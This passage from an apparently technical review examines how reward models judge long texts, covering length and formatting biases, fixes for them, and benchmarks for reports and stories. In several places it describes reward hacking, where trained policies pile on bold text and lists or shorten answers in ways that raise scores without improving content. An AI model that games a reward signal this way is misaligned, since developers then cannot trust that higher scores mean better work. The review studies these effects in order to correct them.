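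A correlation of 94.6 means that the model ordered about 97% of pairs as expected. The researchers trained it with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. In each training pair, the preferred text answered the full request and the rejected text answered a version with requirements removed, so no one had to judge the pairs. The correlation stayed above 91 when GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test texts, so the model's accuracy did not depend only on one writer's habits.

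Ren and colleagues told their three annotators to rank texts by how many requirements each met and not to rely only on general impressions such as fluency. The human rankings therefore confirm that the texts differ as intended, but not that people prefer the more complete ones. The Skywork models learned to predict overall preference, and a text that ignores a required metaphor may still be better overall, so the models' lower scores partly reflect the difference between the two tasks.

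The researchers also used their reward model to train policies with GRPO, a method they call WRL. On WritingBench, a test with about 1,200 writing tasks, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 57.0 to 64.4 out of 100. It reached 61.2 when trained the same way with a Skywork reward model, and 62.1 with an LLM judge. Four other models gained 1.3 to 6.0 points. Research reports were not part of the training, but three models still improved on a checklist of what such reports should contain, passing 10 to 14 percentage points more of the items than before.

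Language models grade these benchmarks, and WritingBench scores some of the same kinds of requirement that the reward model learned to check. On a separate test of long texts that scores qualities individually, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 70.0 to 76.3 on breadth and depth, while its scores for accuracy, coherence and clarity each fell by one to two points. The reward seems to have improved coverage while slightly weakening other qualities.

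WRL's main limitation is that it trains a reward model to check for requirements stated in the request. The council's request includes almost no requirements for the report's content, so there is little to remove. A developer could write out the unstated needs first, which is essentially writing a rubric.

### Correcting for length

Most other remedies try to stop the reward model from using length as evidence. The simplest is to balance the training pairs so that the longer text wins as often as the shorter one, as LitBench did for its story dataset. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed and was 0.62 after balancing. Balancing worked best on Stack Exchange. Although accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, the policy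 trained on the balanced reward model wrote much shorter answers, and LLM judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time.

Another approach separates length from quality inside the reward model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) treats the score as the sum of a quality part and a part proportional to length,

r(x, y) = r_q(x, y) + ρ · length(y)

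and combines this with length-balanced sampling. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Developers train both on the same human preferences and discard the length output before reinforcement learning.

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They average its hidden states for the expanded correct answers, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from the hidden state h of every new text:

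h′ = h − (p · h) p

A scalar reward model computes its score as w · h + b, so the correction lowers the score by (p · h)(w · p). The effect is large only if the text is verbose and the output layer responds to verbosity.

After correction, the correlation between score and length in the older DeBERTa model fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general chatbot requests, four of the five models chose better answers than before, according to an automatic comparison that adjusts for length.

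A correction that removes length bias across many texts can still fail when a reward model is used to compare answers to the same request. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and score across many texts, then subtracts it from each score. This improved 33 reward models on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on five reward models and found that it reduced the overall correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same request, however, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

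The two results can differ because the curve combines texts written for different requests. Suppose a reward model scores bus reports higher than one-line definitions, but its scores for bus reports don't depend on their length. Correcting with the curve would count the difference between the two kinds of request as length bias and lower the score of every longer bus report. Best-of-n and GRPO compare only texts written for the same request, so this new bias against longer reports would affect them, while the lower overall correlation would not help them.

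Developers can also penalise length during reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted up to eight points per 100 tokens while training a small Llama model with GRPO. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the share of factual questions answered correctly also fell, from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence did not change. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. They also reviewed 30 published corrections for such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without shifting the policy towards another.

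### Training on altered copies

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used their rewriting method to create training pairs. They took pairs in which neither text had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected text only. A reward model that gives credit for jargon may now score the rejected text higher, in which case the Bradley–Terry loss corrects the model strongly. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee also create pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity.

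With 500 to 1,000 altered pairs per feature, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from two features.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the altered text | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
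| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the changes for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero. After training, the models chose lengthened answers less often, but their individual choices matched people's only slightly better. The models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so training against these features probably overcorrected. The training pairs always put the feature in the worse text, so a reward model cannot use them to learn when a reader would want a list or a technical term. Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

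### When length is real content

One objection to many of these corrections is that longer texts often contain more of what the reader needs. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, by Bu, Huo and colleagues, argues that earlier methods made reward models less accurate by neglecting the legitimate influence of length on human preferences. Balancing the WebGPT pairs lowered accuracy, which is consistent with this argument, although balancing also discards training data, which could explain the loss.

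Correcting for length can make an accurate reward model worse. Suppose a perfect reward model gives a report one point for each thing the council needs to know, and scores rise by an average of 1.5 points per thousand words. One report covers six of these things in 2,000 words, and another covers eight in 4,000. Subtracting the average effect of length takes three points from the first and six from the second, leaving scores of 3 and 2. The less complete report now scores higher, even though the original scores had no length bias.

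In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that length helped an answer in their tests only when it added information. The judge was GPT-4, so the results describe an LLM's preferences, not people's. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer repeated three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won, and GPT-4 also tended to reject answers padded with unrelated details.

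This suggests removing the effect of length only where the content stays the same. The direction that Fein and colleagues remove comes close to this, because it is derived from pairs of correct answers to the same problem, one an expanded version of the other. Balancing and curve-fitting remove everything that varies with length, including coverage. When the content is fixed, the correct effect of length may even be slightly negative, since people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study rejected about two-thirds of the lengthened answers.

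Padding is harder to distinguish from useful content in reports than in solutions to mathematics problems. An expanded solution still reaches the same answer, so anyone can check that the extra words were unnecessary. In a report, one councillor may consider an extra page on bus maintenance padding, while another may base a decision on it.

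## Structure, presentation and prose style

Annotators may care about a report's formatting, the organisation of its argument and its prose, but a reward model learns formatting far more easily than the other two. Adding headings and a table changes the formatting, moving the recommendation after the costs it depends on changes the organisation, and rewriting a clumsy sentence changes the prose.

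Most chatbots format text in Markdown, which marks a bold phrase with a pair of asterisks on each side and a heading with a hash sign. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures format biases just by counting bold markers, line breaks and exclamation marks.

Counting headings, tables or sentences cannot reveal a misplaced recommendation. An eight-section report can be arranged in 40,320 orders without changing any of these counts. To tell a good order from a bad one, a reward model needs the whole text so that it can relate the sections to one another. Prose is harder to measure than formatting but often requires less context than structure. A reader can judge many clumsy sentences in isolation, but no fixed marker identifies them, and repetition shows only across passages.

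### Where reward models detect formatting

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined how six scalar reward models built on Llama 3.1 represent formatting. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of answers, each pair identical in wording but with Markdown in only one answer. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's hidden states into many separate features, to find features that responded consistently to the markup. Most of the top 100 were in layers 1 to 3, where a model has done little processing of the text. The researchers searched only the first ten layers because the autoencoder represented later ones poorly, so later layers may contain other formatting features.

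They switched off the ten strongest features and tested the reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, RM-Bench includes each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The averages for the six models are:

| Answer with the more elaborate style | Accuracy before | Accuracy with formatting features off |
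|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Style alone changed accuracy by about 42 points before the correction. The correction raised accuracy when formatting was misleading and lowered it when formatting accompanied the right answer. Accuracy in the last row remained close to chance, perhaps partly because many of these pairs also differ in length.

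### How a few pairs create a bias

A reward model needs very few examples to learn to prefer formatted text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with pairs labelled by GPT-4 and removed all those with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of texts that differed only in formatting, and always marked the formatted copy as preferred. After training, they tested the reward models on 200 new pairs of this kind for each format. A model with no formatting bias would prefer the formatted copy about 50% of the time.

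| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row represents at most about 500 pairs. They have such a large effect because only formatting can explain their labels, and because the researchers had removed any pairs that might have counteracted them. Ordinary training data would include some counteracting pairs, so the same number of biased pairs might have less effect.

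Policies trained with these reward models used more bold text and lists than before, even when the reward model's training data contained no formatted examples. The increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring the policy's new texts, as in reinforcement learning, than when the policy learned from a fixed set of scored texts. Zhang and colleagues explain that a policy can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

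Deleting formatted texts from the training data is a poor remedy. It removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench from 71.4% to 64.4%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that filtering made the reward model worse. A better method was to train two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalise any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This reduced the preferences for bold text and lists to 50.5% and 53.0%, and accuracy on the harder chat questions was 72.8%.

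Correcting a reward model's other biases does not necessarily correct its bias towards lists. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a reward model retrained to remove several biases, and found that it preferred the version with a list 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the model it was based on.

### Whether a taste for formatting is an error

Annotators often like formatting too. In votes from Arena, the chatbot-comparison site, Zhang and colleagues found bold text and lists more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. GPT-4's preference for formatting was stronger than the Arena voters' and extended to emojis and links, which the voters did not favour. In the rewriting study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more structured version about as often as reward models did.

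These preferences can be reasonable. A councillor comparing the yearly costs of diesel and electric buses will find them faster in a table than in a paragraph, so a reward model is right to credit the table. People don't always want more formatting, though. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 Arena pairs in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than the other and had at least as much formatting. It selected the pairs for this outcome, so they don't show how common it is.

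The amount of credit a reward model gives formatting is a bigger problem than the fact that it gives any. A Bradley–Terry gap reflects how many annotators agree on a difference, not how much it matters. Bold headings that 88% of annotators prefer therefore create a gap of about 2 points, the same as a false bus range that 88% notice and reject. Both gaps predict people's choices correctly, but a council would much rather have the right range than bold headings. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a preference people really hold can still cause problems in training, because formatting is such an easy way to raise the score.

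A preference for formatting therefore does little harm when a reward model chooses between drafts with equally good content. It becomes an error when it outweighs a difference in content, as in the last row of the RM-Bench results, or when the model scores a draft higher for including a table, regardless of what the table contains.

### Judging the layout of a page

Reward models can learn to judge layout well when the training pairs isolate it. DocReward, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built at Microsoft, scores documents from images of their pages. The researchers collected Word documents written by people, mostly from government archives and the web, and kept those that GPT-5 rated above 8 out of 10 for structure and style. They removed the formatting and had several language models lay out the text again. A model then compared some of these new versions with the originals and improved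 them.

The dataset contains 117,108 pairs of documents with the same text and different layouts. A rule or a language model labelled the training pairs, rather than people judging each one. If a pair included the human original, the original counted as better, a rule the researchers based on inspecting 100 samples. If both versions were machine-made, a language model compared them with the original and chose the closer match. Its choices agreed with human experts on 92.5% of 120 pairs.

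People labelled the 1,443 pairs in the test set and agreed closely with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83). DocReward's larger version matched their preferences on 82.3% of pairs. GPT-5 matched them on 67.7% when it scored each document separately and 68.9% when it was given both together.

DocReward may have learned to recognise human-made documents as a shortcut, since these always won in training. The test set contains six kinds of document, one of which is human originals. If every kind appears equally often, about a third of the test pairs include an original, and recognising it would help DocReward choose correctly in those pairs.

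That shortcut cannot explain DocReward's success in best-of-n selection, where a language model produced all the candidates. Human judges ranked the documents selected by DocReward, by GPT-5 and at random. DocReward's choices won 60.8% of their comparisons and lost 16.9%, while GPT-5's won 37.7% and lost 40.0%.

Liu and colleagues also used DocReward in reinforcement learning to train policies that write code to turn plain text into a formatted document. A basic reward checked that the code ran and preserved the text, and a second version added DocReward's score. Human judges ranked the documents from all six systems, with 1 as the best rank.

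| System | Code ran successfully | Average human rank |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 30% | 4.58 |
| With the basic reward | 98% | 4.06 |
| With DocReward as well | 100% | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 3.18 |
| With the basic reward | 66% | 2.70 |
| With DocReward as well | 78% | 2.02 |

The Qwen results are the clearest evidence that DocReward improved layout, because nearly all of Qwen's code already ran before DocReward's score was added. GPT-4o's code also became more reliable, which may explain part of its improvement in rank. For GPT-4o, the researchers used a version of GRPO that does not update the model's parameters.

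In DocReward, structure covers margins, white space, section breaks and headings. The two documents in a pair contain the same text, so the labels provide little information about whether an argument is in the right order. A bus report with its recommendation in the wrong place, or with invented costs, could still get a high score.

### Coherence and character in stories

Research on stories comes closer to testing how well a long text fits together. *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a test with 1,133 prompts. Each prompt has one preferred story and three rejected ones, so random guessing would score 25%. Four language models scored the stories for qualities such as coherence, creativity and characterisation. People checked the resulting rankings, and ranked the stories themselves when the models disagreed strongly.

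The best existing model at picking the preferred story from four, GPT-4o used as a judge, was right 66.3% of the time. The best scalar reward model, ArmoRM, reached 49.7%, and several others did worse than guessing. These figures would be higher in a pairwise test, because choosing between two stories is easier. Existing models were generally better at judging fluency than creativity or characterisation, which depend more on the whole story.

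Reward models also did much worse when a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the rejected ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that reward models tend to favour machine-written stories. The human story is always the right answer in this part of the test, so a reward model could score well just by recognising human writing.

To improve on these results, the researchers trained StoryReward on about 100,000 pairs from four sources:

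- **Readers' behaviour:** about 6,000 pairs of human-written stories, with the more widely read story preferred.
- **Damaged copies:** about 30,000 pairs in which a language model rewrote part of a human story, such as its ending, and the original was preferred.
- **Guided continuations:** about 10,000 pairs of machine-written continuations, with preference given to the one whose writer had seen the human author's version.
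- **AI judgements:** the remaining pairs, in which a language model chose between two machine-written stories.

The damaged copies are especially relevant to structure, because a new ending can contradict everything before it while each sentence still reads well. A developer could make similar pairs from reports by moving a recommendation or changing it so it no longer follows from the costs.

The version of StoryReward built on Qwen3 scored 75.0% on StoryRMB and 77.5% on the prompts where coherence mattered most. Qwen3 had scored 53.5% as an untrained judge. The version built on Llama 3.1 scored 61.4%, lower than GPT-4o.

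The best-of-16 results are stronger evidence because people ranked the stories and a language model wrote all of them, so a reward model could not do well just by recognising human writing. The Qwen version's choices beat those of five scalar reward models in 68–75% of comparisons and lost in 14–26%. These comparisons did not include GPT-4o, the strongest existing judge.

### Creative writing without obvious faults

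Many reward models may do well on ordinary tests because the worse text in a pair contains a clear mistake. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage in *Beyond Correctness*. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in genres from poetry to product reviews. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed those with serious errors. Trained annotators graded each remaining text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

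The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy of 52.7% for scalar reward models and 81.8% for generative ones, but these figures are not comparable. The first is an average across four models and two languages, while the second is one model's best result in English.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
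| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Averaged the same way as the scalar models, the generative models reach about 64.6%, an advantage of 12 points instead of 29. This advantage depends heavily on one model. The other two average 58%, so writing out reasoning does not by itself explain the best result. In the LitBench story tests, a generative model was less accurate when it reasoned before giving its verdict.

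The scalar average may not be accurate either. The published English results for AceMath and the larger Skywork model are identical in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. AceMath was also designed for mathematics. Scalar models trained on readers' votes did much better on LitBench, so the low scores here may reflect the models' training data more than limits of the scalar design.

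The researchers emphasise that accuracy varies greatly by genre, but some of these results are based on very few texts. The Chinese poetry scores include 18.2%, 27.3% and 81.8%, which would correspond to 2, 3 and 9 correct answers out of 11.

The texts are also not closely matched in length, although the researchers excluded pairs with large differences. Preferred English texts average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long texts account for much of the gap. A model that favoured length would probably have some advantage, which makes the near-chance scores more striking.

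### Learning from professional edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained their Writing Quality Reward Models on AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, with the edited version as the preferred one. Each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10. The collection has 1,282 pairs, 1,000 of them for training, and each paragraph is 150 to 400 words long.

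The best model, a small one based on ModernBERT, averaged 74.3% on a benchmark of five datasets. The researchers also tested Pangram, which detects AI-written text and was not designed to judge quality.

| Test pairs | Who judged | Writing quality model | Pangram | GPT-4o as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror: human against AI writing | Experts | 99.8% | 100.0% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice: stories of 1,500–3,000 words | Experts | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
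| LAMP: mainly AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic: two human-written texts | Experts | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena: two AI-written texts | Crowd workers | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |

The first row is weak evidence of how well the model judges prose, because an AI-text detector gets a perfect score there without judging quality. Without that row, the model's average falls to about 68%. The 67.3% for pairs of human-written texts is better evidence, since detecting AI writing doesn't help there. GPT-4o nearly always preferred the AI text in the first row.

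The model did no better than chance at predicting the crowd workers' choices. Crowd workers may prefer different writing than professional editors do, but their labels may also be noisy, since the best of the other systems reached only 59.6% accuracy. Training on professional edits may therefore not produce writing that ordinary readers prefer.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested the model with nine professional writers. For each of 100 AI drafts, a language model produced 20 edited versions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Without knowing the scores, the writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft.

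Overall, the experts agreed with the model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual expert preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the difference was half a point or less, and 80% when it exceeded three points. Small score differences between good drafts therefore carry little information, but GRPO still turns them into advantages.

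The model also responds to small improvements. When the researchers applied a professional's edits to a paragraph one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit. This makes it useful for revising sentences, but not necessarily for judging whole texts. In tests by Xia and colleagues, a Writing Quality Reward Model picked the preferred story from four only 24.0% of the time, about the same as guessing.

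### Prose that is hard to read

Grammatical and well-formatted prose can still be hard to follow. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that earlier research has linked to reading difficulty. One is a stack of three or more nouns, as in "depot charging cost estimate". Another is an inanimate subject with a verb that normally takes a living subject, as in "winter eats the range". They also measured rare word combinations and the distance between related words in a sentence.

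The study compared 14 language models with human writing from similar settings. The nine most capable models all used more inanimate subjects of this kind and more rare word combinations than people did. Most also used more stacked nouns and placed related words further apart. The study did not test readers, so it did not measure how much these constructions reduce understanding.

Clark and colleagues think the pattern more likely comes from training on tasks with checkable answers, where a model gets a reward for being right even if its wording is hard to follow, than from training on human preferences. They point out that preference training has tended to make texts longer, whereas these constructions compress meaning into fewer words.

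To test the effect of compression, one study used GRPO to train a small Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. The model learned to prefer shorter constructions, such as leaving out an optional "that". It did the same in similar phrases it had not seen in training, but this preference extended to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without a KL penalty.

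Developers use length penalties to discourage padding. A policy can shorten a bus report by cutting a repetitive paragraph or by packing the same content into denser sentences, and the penalty rewards both. The tendency can change, however. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features.

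## How well the scores agree with quality in tests

Researchers test a reward model by checking whether its scores rank texts in the same order as earlier judgements by people or other models. Most of these tests use short texts, but two recent ones use long texts. Their results conflict on whether scalar reward models or LLM judges are better.

### Three measures of accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred text the higher score. Best-of-n accuracy is the share of sets of n texts in which the best text gets the highest score. Full-ranking accuracy is the share of sets in which the scores put all n texts in the right order.

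If four bus reports rank A, B, C, D in quality and a reward model orders them B, A, C, D, it gets five of the six pairs right, a pairwise accuracy of 83%. The set still counts as a failure on the other two measures.

The measures also differ in how often guessing succeeds. A random guess has a 1 in n chance of picking the best of n texts and a 1 in n! chance of putting them all in the right order.

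| Success rate of guessing | Two texts | Three texts | Four texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best-of-n accuracy | 50% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Full-ranking accuracy | 50% | 16.7% | 4.2% |

An extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives a rough conversion between the first two measures. If a reward model prefers the best text to any single rival with probability p, its odds are o = p / (1 − p), and it picks the best of n texts with probability

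o / (o + n − 1)

A pairwise accuracy of 75% can correspond to 50% on sets of four, and 75% on sets of four can correspond to 90% on pairs. The same accuracy on two tests can therefore reflect very different performance.

All three measures use only the order of the scores, so a reward model that scores a good report 0.01 points above a bad one does as well on them as a model that scores it three points above.

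### Five kinds of long text

Huang and colleagues built Long-form RewardBench from five kinds of request: questions from Quora, questions with retrieved documents, chatbot requests, writing tasks and mathematics problems. More than 15 language models wrote the texts, which average about 3,000 tokens.

AI models and an automatic check, rather than people, judged the texts. For the first four kinds of request, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each request and graded the texts against them. The researchers chose a preferred text and three with lower grades, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the preferred text clearly better than each of the others. In mathematics, an automatic check decided which answers were correct, and the reward models chose between only two answers. Guessing would score about 32% overall.

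| Model | Type | Quora questions | With documents | Chat | Writing | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 billion parameters | Scalar | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
| Malik and colleagues' model, 70 billion | Scalar | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
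| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 60.9 |

The top five overall scores are too close to rank, because each has a sampling error of about one point. The small Skywork model also owes its place to the Quora questions. It got 87.5% of them right and a larger model from the same series got 85.9%, while the other 20 models in the published results scored between 46.5% and 61.1%. On an equal average of the other four columns, the small Skywork model scores 71.9, GPT-4.1 scores 76.9 and the 70-billion-parameter scalar model scores 77.4. The best scalar models and the best LLM judges still score about the same, but the evidence that a very small model can match them is weak.

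The paper does not explain the Quora result. One possible explanation is that the Skywork models' 26 million training pairs, which come from many public datasets, include similar questions.

GPT-4o's low score is also surprising, because most of the labels were based on its own grades. For those grades, it assessed the texts against explicit criteria, and Gemini then removed doubtful cases. When GPT-4o was tested as a judge, it had no set criteria to apply.

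The preferred texts are longer on average, by 44% for Quora questions, 55% for questions with documents, 33% for chat and writing, and 5% for mathematics. Huang and colleagues argue that longer texts often contain more useful information. Most of the preferred texts also came from strong commercial models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models, so a reward model could do well partly by recognising the style of stronger models.

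The same test produced the earlier finding that training on longer texts helps generative reward models but makes little difference to scalar ones. Generative models built on Qwen did much better than those built on Llama, so the base model matters too.

### Research reports of similar length

*DeepResearch RewardBench* is closer to what the council asked for. AI research agents and language models with web search wrote its reports, which cover subjects such as finance and technology and are mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. It has 331 comparisons, made up of 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four.

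Language models again supplied the first judgements. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded some reports on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, using criteria generated for each task. For others, o3-mini checked how many points they covered from a weighted list written by experts. The researchers then kept only sets of reports whose grades were fairly close and whose lengths, excluding links, were within 10% of each other.

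Three annotators, each with a PhD or studying for one, ranked the reports in every set using the same criteria. Their agreement was 63% at first and rose to about 85% after discussion. The researchers dropped the sets that remained in dispute.

| Model | Type | Pairs | Best of three | Best of four | Average, including full rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 81.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
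| Qwen3-235B Instruct | LLM judge | 81.3 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 71.3 |
| Malik and colleagues' model, 70 billion | Scalar | 66.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 | 63.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | Scalar | 68.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 61.6 |
| Guessing | | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 36 |

The best LLM judge leads the best scalar model by 15 points, far more than sampling error can explain. The results for sets of four are less certain because there are only 33 sets, so a single set can change a score by three points.

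GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model on pairs, at 92%, but scored 60% when it had to choose among three reports. By the conversion formula, 92% on pairs would correspond to about 85% on sets of three, so the extra option explains only part of the drop. Having to read several long reports at once may also contribute. Shuffling the order of the reports changed some judges' accuracy by up to seven points.

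When LLM judges graded each report separately, their accuracy fell by an average of 24.8 points for pairs, 26.0 for sets of three and 28.4 for sets of four. Qwen3-235B Instruct got only 52.5% of the pairs right this way. The judges gave most reports a grade of 80 or 85, so many reports tied, and a tie counted as an error.

Huang and colleagues also found that models scored lower when they graded texts one at a time. GPT-4.1's overall score fell from 74.6 to 53.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 73.6 to 40.8. Giving half credit for ties would narrow these gaps, but tied scores don't train a policy to favor either text.

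Scalar models score one text at a time, and in both tests the best of them beat LLM judges that also scored texts singly. The two tests' results therefore conflict only for judges that see the texts side by side. Side-by-side judging is practical for choosing between two drafts but takes a lot of compute for the larger groups in GRPO.

### What the judges got wrong

*DeepResearch RewardBench* examined 52 wrong verdicts by Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out why LLM judges fail on research reports. The verdicts come from 20 hard cases in which at least two of these judges were wrong.

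| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The judge used different criteria from those behind the label | 63.5% |
| The judge lacked knowledge and rejected a true claim | 7.7% |
| The judge overlooked missing or invented sources | 7.7% |
| The judge mistook structure or length for depth | 7.7% |
| Other, mainly verdicts without any reasoning | 13.5% |

The largest group includes two reports on whether reinforcement learning or distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) works better for small language models. The experts' list gave the most weight to explaining why distillation works better. The preferred report covered that explanation and earned 10 of 18 points, while the other earned 6. All three judges chose the lower-scoring report, which had more recent sources and specific test results.

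This is an error only if the list is right about what matters. The judges never saw the list, and a reader who wanted current evidence could reasonably agree with them. A large share of these "errors" may therefore be disagreements about priorities. More capable judges would not necessarily make fewer of them, but stating the priorities in the request might reduce the number.

The smaller groups contain clearer mistakes. Two reports on Chinese films gave the same correct box-office figure of 154.46 *yi* (hundred million) yuan, about $2.1 billion. Qwen misread *yi* as a billion and called the figure fabricated in only one of the reports. In another case, Gemini noted that a report's citations might not be real but still preferred the report because it was specific.

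Qwen made most of the knowledge errors and DeepSeek made most of the errors about structure, so combining judges from different developers could reduce both. It would not help with the largest group of errors, which was about equally common in all three judges.

### Why the two tests disagree

Several models took both tests, which makes it easier to see where the results diverge.

| Model | Type | Huang and colleagues (guessing: 32) | *DeepResearch RewardBench* (guessing: 36) |
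|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Malik and colleagues' model, 70 billion | Scalar | 74.4 | 63.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | Scalar | 71.5 | 61.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 billion | Scalar | 74.9 | 59.8 |

The scalar models lost 10 to 15 points on research reports, while the judges changed by about five points or less. Neither test varied one condition at a time, so any explanation for the difference is an inference.

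Length probably explains only a small part of the difference between the two tests. Scalar models may have benefited in the first test because the preferred texts were longer, and the second test reduced that benefit by matching texts for length. But the small Skywork model did worst on questions with documents, where the preferred texts were longer by the widest margin, and some newer reward models penalise length. The matching was also imperfect, since one published example from the second test compares a report with another four times as long.

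The source of the labels could also favour some judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest on research reports, is from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied many of the labels. But Qwen3-235B, which is from a different family, scored only one point lower, and in the first test GPT-4o scored poorly against labels based on its own grades. A shared model family therefore cannot have affected the scores much, although labels from language models may still favour LLM judges in general.

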